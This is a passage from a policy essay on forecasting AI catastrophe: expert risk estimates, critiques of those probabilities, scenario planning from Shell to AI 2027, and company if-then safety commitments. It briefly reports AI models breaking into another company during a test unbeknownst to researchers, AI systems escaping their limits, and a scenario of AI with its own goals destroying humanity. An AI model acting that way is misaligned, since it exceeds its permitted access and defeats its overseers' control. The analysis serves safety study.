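The same researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that can automate every occupation. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If the wording of a question can shift a date by half a century, it may well shift estimates of the probability of extinction too.

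In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the views of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts gave their estimates anonymously over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%.

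The study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the tournament, which helps explain why its results sound far more alarming. It counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The categories also overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several of them.

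These figures are therefore estimates of different quantities, and their average would be meaningless. The difference between the tournament's 3% in 2022 and AI Impacts' 10% in late 2024 does not establish a trend, because the second figure includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher can favour either policy without settling on a probability of catastrophe.

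### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard all such estimates. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic that a probability is right only by pointing to past cases, a reliable model or her own forecasting record, and they think all three fail for AI existential risk.

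Past cases help estimate the probability of an event only if they resemble it. People have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build an AI far more capable than themselves, or lose control of it. They accept that no event is wholly unique and that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

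A model can replace past cases when the system is simple enough. No one has observed an asteroid destroying a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how much energy it would take to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology.

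Small AI incidents have since begun to appear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Analysts can now count cases in which AI systems escaped their limits, but they have no law connecting the number of minor escapes with the chance of a catastrophic one, so they cannot extrapolate from small events to large ones as they can with asteroids.

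A forecaster's record is a weak test of whether she overestimates very small probabilities. Suppose she says 1% whenever the true probability is one in a million. Under the squared-error score used in the geopolitical tournaments, this mistake worsens her score by an average of only 0.0001 per question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be confident that the other would score better. With a logarithmic scoring rule, it would still take about a hundred million.

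These enormous numbers depend on judging forecasters by their total scores. One could instead look only at the events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If her estimates were right and the events were independent, the chance that none of 300 such events would happen is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A few hundred rare events could therefore expose a forecaster who greatly exaggerates. It is harder to find events on which her judgment works as it does for AI, because nobody knows which events those are.

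Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. They add that an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the high end of her range, because some scoring rules penalize her far more for dismissing an event that happens than for overrating one that doesn't.

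Part of this effect is ordinary averaging. If someone finds 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% equally plausible, the average is about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. If she accepts Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument about ranges, she should act on the 3.4%, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. But the average depends almost entirely on how much weight she gives the 10%, and she has no evidence to settle that.

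Narayanan and Kapoor's final argument is that a democratic government must be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and that a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk is not an adequate explanation. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and adopt policies that work for a range of risk estimates and would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible.

### The case for using them anyway

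Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament paper who later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about them. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news articles contained confident but conflicting predictions about whether it would. The combined Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion.

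She is right about vague words, and her point is supported by the fact that forecasts become less accurate when they are rounded. But the Ukraine question had a clear answer within weeks, so it is evidence for a kind of forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. They favour forecasts of AI milestones that are unambiguous and matter outside a laboratory.

Hickman thinks forecasts of catastrophe are valuable mainly for identifying the events that might come before one. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, thinks it 1% likely that an AI-enabled cyberattack will black out the United States for a day, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in a thousand already gives one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated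 total. Hickman does not mention the inconsistency, but it supports her case because others could find it only once the numbers were written down.

However, near-term events may not settle the disagreement. The tournament participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so the next few years may give them little reason to converge.

Another reply, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. The reader added that they should also ask whether their preferred policies would be any good if the risk were high.

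Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. This rule is reasonable for many laws, but it is a view about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and it does not follow from the unreliability of forecasts. People who never agreed to the risk could equally ask the developers to justify imposing it.

The break-even method shows when the difference between the tournament's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, matters for policy. With the invented payoffs used earlier, permitting free development is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is below 5.9%, or below about 0.5% if the catastrophe is ten times as bad. Both medians are below the first threshold, so either would support permitting free development. Only the lower median is below the second, so a government that won't choose between the medians would still be choosing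 a policy that suits one better than the other.

A second reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a forecast of extinction already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Better forecasters would not solve this problem. An estimate of 0.38% may mean that AI is not very dangerous, or that it is very dangerous and governments will act in time. In the second case, a government that relaxed because of the low figure would push the risk above it. Climate modellers can describe a path without climate policy, but no such baseline exists for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable just to sell them.

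The numbers are therefore good evidence that many informed people do not consider the risk negligible, but poor evidence for any particular probability. So they give little support to a policy that would be right if the probability were 3% but wrong if it were 0.4%.

### Storytellers and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a method that combines stories with probabilities. They think the main difficulty with AI is that analysts have not yet imagined many of the events they need to estimate. One team would write detailed accounts of catastrophes, and an independent team of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost.

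American insurers already do part of this. The federal terrorism insurance programme sends them a description of an invented attack and asks what they would have to pay. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contains 100 pounds of explosive and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres north-east. Each insurer estimates what it would lose through property damage, business interruption and medical costs for workers in the area.

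The scenario is precise enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers are inside the zone. But the programme mainly collects estimates of losses, not of how often such attacks happen, so it is a precedent for only half of what Carpenter and colleagues propose.

They sort possible catastrophes into three classes: events that have happened, events that people have only imagined, and events that nobody has thought of, which they label with a Latin phrase meaning "God alone knows". Each new story moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one, and occasionally an event happens and moves into the observed class. Nothing moves back, because the model assumes that people record every story and forget none.

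To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula. The total loss by time $t$ is

$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$,

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. If catastrophes of one kind arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year and cost $\xi$ on average, the expected loss is $\lambda\xi$ a year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the underwriters read two stories. They expect an event like the first once in 200 years, costing $40 billion, and an event like the second once in 50 years, costing $5 billion. The expected losses are $200 million and $100 million a year, or $300 million together. The agency running the exercise adds this to the estimate for events that have already happened, publishes the result and commissions another story.

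Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does not speculate systematically and so takes account of only a fraction $\pi_k$ of each imagined risk $k$. She underestimates the expected loss by

$\sum_k (1-\pi_k)\lambda_k\xi_k$.

If she accounts for a quarter of each risk in the example, she arrives at $75 million and misses $225 million. Speculating helps most in the early rounds, and it helps less if she would have improved without it. The agency should continue as long as the next story is worth more than it costs to write and underwrite.

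The model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the truth, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The model assumes that the underwriters' mistakes in judging losses average out to zero. If they expected the first event once in 20 years instead of once in 200, their combined estimate would become $2.1 billion, and by the same formula the analyst's "error" would become seven times as large, although the actual risk would be unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully here, because the underwriters have no past cases from which to estimate the rate.

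Carpenter and colleagues expect that separating the two teams will prevent panic. A writer may get carried away by her own story, while an experienced underwriter can read it coldly and give it a very low frequency. The model depends on underwriters behaving this way, and Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters give some reason to doubt that they will. Added detail swayed those forecasters, even though they had not written the story either.

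Each detailed story must also stand for a whole class of similar events, because the chance of a bomb at exactly that corner at exactly 11 a.m. is practically zero. Someone must decide how wide each class is, and the classes must not overlap, or the total will count some losses twice.

The simple version of the model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently and that their average cost is finite. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that damage can spread from one sector to another. An AI system with its own goals might deliberately choose something nobody had imagined, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret. Assuming a finite average cost excludes the case that worried Weitzman. Extinction fits the formula especially badly, because it cannot recur at a yearly rate and would leave nobody to make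 a claim.

The stories may be more useful than the totals. In one, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a cheap nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars. Carpenter and colleagues look for steps where someone could have stopped him. For instance, if the AI company detected his questions, the security services could check laboratories for the materials. A government can compare the cost of such a safeguard with the harm in the story without agreeing on how often such an attack would happen.

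Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the full method, and say the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it. In a small first trial, several groups of underwriters could read the same story and estimate frequencies independently. If their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, as estimates in the tournament did, the agency would know not to add them up.

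## Scenario planning from Shell to AI 2027

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote stories about the future without estimating how likely each one was. They wanted managers to test their plans against several futures instead of relying on one forecast. Many companies and governments have since copied this method, called scenario planning.

In April 2025, two groups published opposing accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027* describes one detailed path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society slowly, and declines to offer scenarios.

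### Shell before the oil shock

From 1965, Shell planned with a computer system that projected its business six years ahead and assumed that the world would go on much as before. Oil facilities take longer than six years to build and pay for themselves. Pierre Wack headed the division that developed scenarios as an alternative. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that the first ones did not help managers decide anything. Shell's French company, for example, built four scenarios from whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, but managers already knew that both were uncertain.

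The planners made progress when they separated what was still uncertain from what was already settled. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict floods downstream over the following week. Wack called such events *predetermined elements*. They have happened, or almost certainly will, but their consequences have not yet unfolded.

Shell's planners studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend all the money it would earn by pumping them quickly, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start shrinking within about five years, and it would then gain more from higher prices than from higher output. The United States, Europe and Japan were importing more oil every year. The planners concluded that producers would restrict supply, though nobody could say when,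 or how consumers would react.

In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios to top management. In three of them, the supply of oil was disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. In the other three, there was enough oil, and the planners included these mainly to show managers what their existing plans took for granted. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of finding enough oil. If there were five such regions and their results were independent, the chance of success in all five would be $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. The detail in this scenario made managers notice how many things had to go right, even though extra detail often makes a story seem more probable.

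Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios, with one of the milder scenarios as a check. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret cutting back on refineries and tankers too early. That October, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo and prices soared.

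### How good the evidence is

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to this episode, but Wack's own account is fairly modest. The disruption came roughly two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had projected. No more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them in the months after the presentations, and the embargo itself convinced many of the doubters.

Wack also considered the disruption scenarios the most likely, and by 1973 he was certain that a disruption would come. So Shell's success came partly from a good forecast, based on careful study of what the producers wanted. The other scenarios helped to persuade managers who did not want to believe that forecast.

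*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) emphasizes that scenarios should be plausible rather than probable. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. They found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors, despite the "mythology" about the 1970s. This finding carries some weight because insiders had good reason to look for such examples. Wilkinson and Kupers still think that scenarios made managers more willing to question their assumptions and quicker to adapt in a crisis.

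A case study by Vecchiato gives some support to this view. Shell's scenarios for Russia did not foresee the changes that later occurred there, but they had drawn managers' attention to gas, pipelines and an increasingly interventionist government. Vecchiato credits the scenarios with helping Shell respond, though we cannot tell from one company's history how its managers would have done without them. Companies may also publish scenarios for other reasons. *Ghost in a Shell*, a critical history, argues that Shell used its scenarios to answer claims by oil exporters and environmental thinkers that oil was running out.

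Controlled evidence on scenario planning is scarce. Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgment, all with students as participants. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made participants less sensitive to how a problem was framed. A field study linked scenario planning with faster company growth, but this may be because successful companies have more money to spend on planners. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire (2022) still described the need for evidence as pressing.

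### Scenarios against forecasts in an imaginary fishery

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery to meet several goals despite serious uncertainty. Everyone used a decision-support tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of strategies. One group's tool gave best-estimate probabilities, while the other's presented alternative scenarios, according to Columbia University's description of the project.

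The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios picked robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

This is evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty affects what people choose, but not that the people with scenarios chose better. As in the example of the polluted lake, a robust strategy helps people who have reason to doubt the forecast, but if the forecast is sound, they would have done somewhat better by relying on it.

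The researchers had also started from a broader hypothesis. According to Columbia University's *Subaward*, a notice about the project, earlier work suggested that scenarios help people design more options, and more adaptive ones. Designing options is closer to what Shell wanted from scenarios, and it is a different task from choosing among strategies that someone else has prepared.

### AI 2027: one path, two endings

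*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the scenario as the sequel to a forecast he wrote in 2021, which later read like a slightly garbled history of the following four years.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research. Its systems take over coding and then the rest of the research, so each generation arrives faster than the one before. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, while a race with China discourages it from slowing down. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, and AI systems with their own goals wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps AI under control, but a small group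 of people ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland explained the choice of a single path in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one contains specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if a particular one is unlikely. The scenario's overall pace matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

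Readers may treat a single story as a prediction. Shell had a related problem when it wrote three scenarios, because managers took the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 it usually wrote two. Both endings of *AI 2027* assume that AI advances very rapidly, and they differ in how people respond. A government could use them to compare responses to rapid progress, but not to learn how those responses would work if progress were slow.

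### AI as Normal Technology: slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also oppose basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, start from a different causal chain. In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

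Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to influence them even if the technology improves very fast. They therefore don't see a new model's success or failure as much evidence about their view. They also expect people to be able to control AI without first solving *alignment*, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations.

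They prefer a policy of *resilience*, which means building the capacity to respond to harms nobody predicted. They point out that the mental health effects of chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. Resilience resembles a robust strategy because it does not depend on a forecast. But it works only if society can recover from the first serious failures and learn from them, and in the worst ending of *AI 2027* nobody is left to do so.

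Narayanan and Kapoor say the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. They decline to write scenarios for later decades because they think the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do. Their account therefore avoids the false precision of a dated story, but it is harder to check. They do make some testable predictions, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

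### Where the two accounts collide

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, not the most careful. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited hospitals and courts, which adopt new prediction tools slowly. The reply cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system.

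Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered a similar point. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both findings can be true because individuals can adopt a tool quickly while institutions change slowly.

Neither finding tests the central claim of *AI 2027*, which requires fast adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own systems and face few of the restrictions that slow adoption in hospitals.

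The two sides also disagree about why some technologies take so long. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. According to the rebuttal, the delay may instead reflect how much data current AI needs to learn, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months. This is a good objection to treating twenty years as a fixed minimum. But even if a car could learn to drive in a week, its developers would still need time to convince regulators that it was safe.

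The main dispute is about what happens if AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce systems capable enough to remove outside obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot overcome limits outside the system. No one has observed an AI capable enough to settle the question, and past technologies are weak evidence because none of them could do research.

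### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so it can be compared with events. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), estimated that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
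| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on averaging across categories, a method chosen because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. Progress on one important measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, was 104% of the pace expected on the model's central path, but 66% of the pace on the originally published path, which contained an error.

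Another part of the shortfall comes from a revised estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project said in a comment that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025. It had made the estimate before a trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a later comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders wrote that company revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was roughly back on track.

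The authors used the 65% to revise the scenario's dates. In the scenario, fully automated coding arrives about 21 months after publication. The revised figure is $21/0.65$, or about 32 months, which puts it in late 2027, with superintelligence following by mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This is a sensible way to use a detailed story, but it assumes that the rest of the path will be wrong by the same proportion as the first part. The graded predictions cover only 2025, before the story's rapid acceleration begins, so their accuracy is little evidence that the acceleration will happen. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is another reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions remarkably accurate but its predictions about social effects mostly wrong in direction, and Kokotajlo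 conceded the point.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August 2026, the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly further.

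### What both camps endorse

In November 2025, authors from both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both camps think AI will remain a fairly normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade.

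They agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. When they published *AI 2027*, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so even then all three thought the scenario was somewhat faster than the most likely course.

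They also jointly support several policies:

- Invest in alignment research, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop other ways to control it.
- Keep current AI from running critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on its own.
- Require developers of the most capable AI to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test their systems.
- Strengthen protection for whistleblowers and for outside safety researchers.
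- Build enough expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
- Help useful AI spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible.
- Watch for companies making rapid advances in secret.

Each camp thinks these measures would be worthwhile in the future it expects. That makes them attractive to a government that cannot tell which camp is right, but it does not make them a robust strategy. Suppose, with invented figures, that any result of at least 50 is acceptable. Doing nothing yields 60 if AI develops slowly and 0 if it develops fast, while adopting the measures yields 70 and 20. The government should adopt them because they improve the result in both futures, but if AI develops fast, the result will still be far below 50.

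The AI Futures authors' views suggest such a gap. They expect other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, leaving alignment as the crucial defence, and both camps agree that alignment is unsolved. Like the smallest of the Colorado portfolios, the joint list contains only what both sides accept, so it omits restrictions that one camp may consider essential and the other harmful.

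The list therefore covers only what the two stories have in common. It is still valuable, partly because several of the measures would help show which story is closer to the truth. A government with auditors and technical staff inside the process would see a sudden acceleration earlier than one that relied on company announcements.

### Futures outside both stories

A robust strategy would also have to cope with futures that neither camp describes. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mention a long stagnation in AI, which could follow a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit or a public backlash. They say stagnation would substantially change the strategic problem, but they do not develop the scenario. In such a future, a policy of spreading AI through the economy might leave businesses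 dependent on suppliers that were running out of money.

Strong AGI could also arrive gradually, perhaps in the 2040s, after decades of real-world use of AI. Institutions would then have more time to adapt than in *AI 2027*, but they might also have handed over many important decisions to AI before anyone saw a reason to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this scenario possible but too far off for useful planning.

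Rapid progress might also spread across many developers, including some that let anyone download their models. *AI 2027* gives one company a clear lead, and the joint list's warning about secret advances makes most sense if a few companies are ahead. If progress were widespread, inspecting a few leading companies would not reveal what the other developers were doing.

The joint list also barely covers relations between rival states. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat a stable international security system as a precondition for any benefit from AI in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. Searching scenarios by computer, as was done for the Colorado, could help find combinations that no scenario writer had considered, but it requires a model of how AI affects society, and the two camps disagree about that model.

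### From forecasts to triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and they could prepare for AGI arriving early in the same way. Some inputs to the forecasts, such as investment and the growth of computing power, can still guide near-term decisions. These inputs are probably the closest equivalent to Shell's predetermined elements.

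The report also calls for forecasters to estimate how the outlook would change under different policies. That would help with a weakness of the usual estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which already include a guess about what governments will do.

According to the report's disclosure, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the draft. Human researchers supplied the outlines, revised the text and checked its claims. They found invented references and misattributed quotations in the drafts, and each co-author then checked every reference in the full manuscript. They noticed no systematic bias, but acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, so it is awkward that products of three such organisations wrote the first drafts. Readers can judge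 the recommendations on their merits, but the models' agreement with them is not independent support.

The report's most practical proposal is to set explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would require planners to revise assumptions that depend on AGI arriving late. Planners should base safety measures on new capabilities, but they can base policy for workers on actual job losses.

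These triggers are less demanding than those in the Thames plan because they start a review rather than a particular measure. They may also come too late. Suppose the automated share of AI research doubles every six months and a government needs 18 months to put a safeguard in place. If the safeguard must be ready when the share reaches 50%, work has to start three doublings earlier, at $50\%/2^3 = 6.25\%$.

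Someone also has to measure the share, and Sarma and colleagues think the leading AI companies are best placed to do it. But they expect the companies to hesitate to publish their results while competitors don't publish theirs. They suggest that the companies agree on common measurements through voluntary commitments, or that governments help them share the information.

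## If-then commitments at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, set out the general design of these *if-then commitments*, as he calls them, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises to have certain safeguards in place before a model acquires it. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the company delays the model's release or stops developing it. This is a staged commitment like the Thames plan, except that the trigger is a capability instead of a water level.

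### Karnofsky's example

Karnofsky uses chemical and biological weapons as an example. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of them want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that protection. He therefore sets the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, at a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

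Once a model reaches the tripwire, the company has to meet two conditions. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice. It must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not release or even store the model. In practice, it would probably have to stop development at the first warning signs.

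Testing for the capability is the hard part. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but this would be slow and far too dangerous. Researchers could instead give novices similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the AI and record where the advice helps most. In 2024 most testers used much simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology, which are deliberately easier than advising on a weapon. A model that does badly on these tests is probably well below the tripwire, but one that does well could be at the tripwire or far short of it. Karnofsky suggests that companies leave a buffer by acting when tests show that the tripwire is near.

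### How far the design avoids probabilities

Someone who thinks dangerous models are a year away and someone who thinks they will never arrive can sign the same commitment without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. The first expects it to lead to safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than some testing.

They do have to agree roughly on what would happen if a model had the capability. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of the example, that the commitment's benefits exceed its costs. Suppose that an attack would cost $10 trillion and that one in ten people who tried it with an unprotected model would succeed. Each attempt then has an expected cost of $1 trillion. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year and stop every attempt are worth having if there would otherwise be more than one attempt every thousand years. People who agree on little else about AI could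 probably agree that there would be. But if the company has to stop development instead, at a cost of $100 billion a year, the break-even rate rises to one attempt every ten years, and many people would doubt that attempts would be that frequent.

With these invented figures, the probability of the risk matters a great deal to the case for promising a pause, but hardly at all to the case for promising cheap safeguards. Anthropic has kept its promises of cheap safeguards and dropped most of its promises to pause.

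Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were better suited to sudden disasters that a company can prevent than to harms that build up through many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he suggested that early commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to overtake the company.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

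Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 3 required strong protection against misuse and theft of the model weights. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would need. It promised to pause training and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

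The first version also required Anthropic to design tests that would give warning while a model was still at least a factor of six below a dangerous one in *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists a few lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it dropped the figure of six, extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

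Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025. That month it also revised the security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous advice by tricking a model than by stealing one, and that only a few employees could steal one. The argument is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a standard it will soon have to meet.

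Even so, this episode is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. Anthropic says that to comply with its commitment, it developed increasingly accurate *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold, but it acted as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

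### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not reached the next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

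This mattered because Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, students stopped cooperating when they did not know where the danger began. An unclear threshold also did little to encourage AI companies to cooperate.

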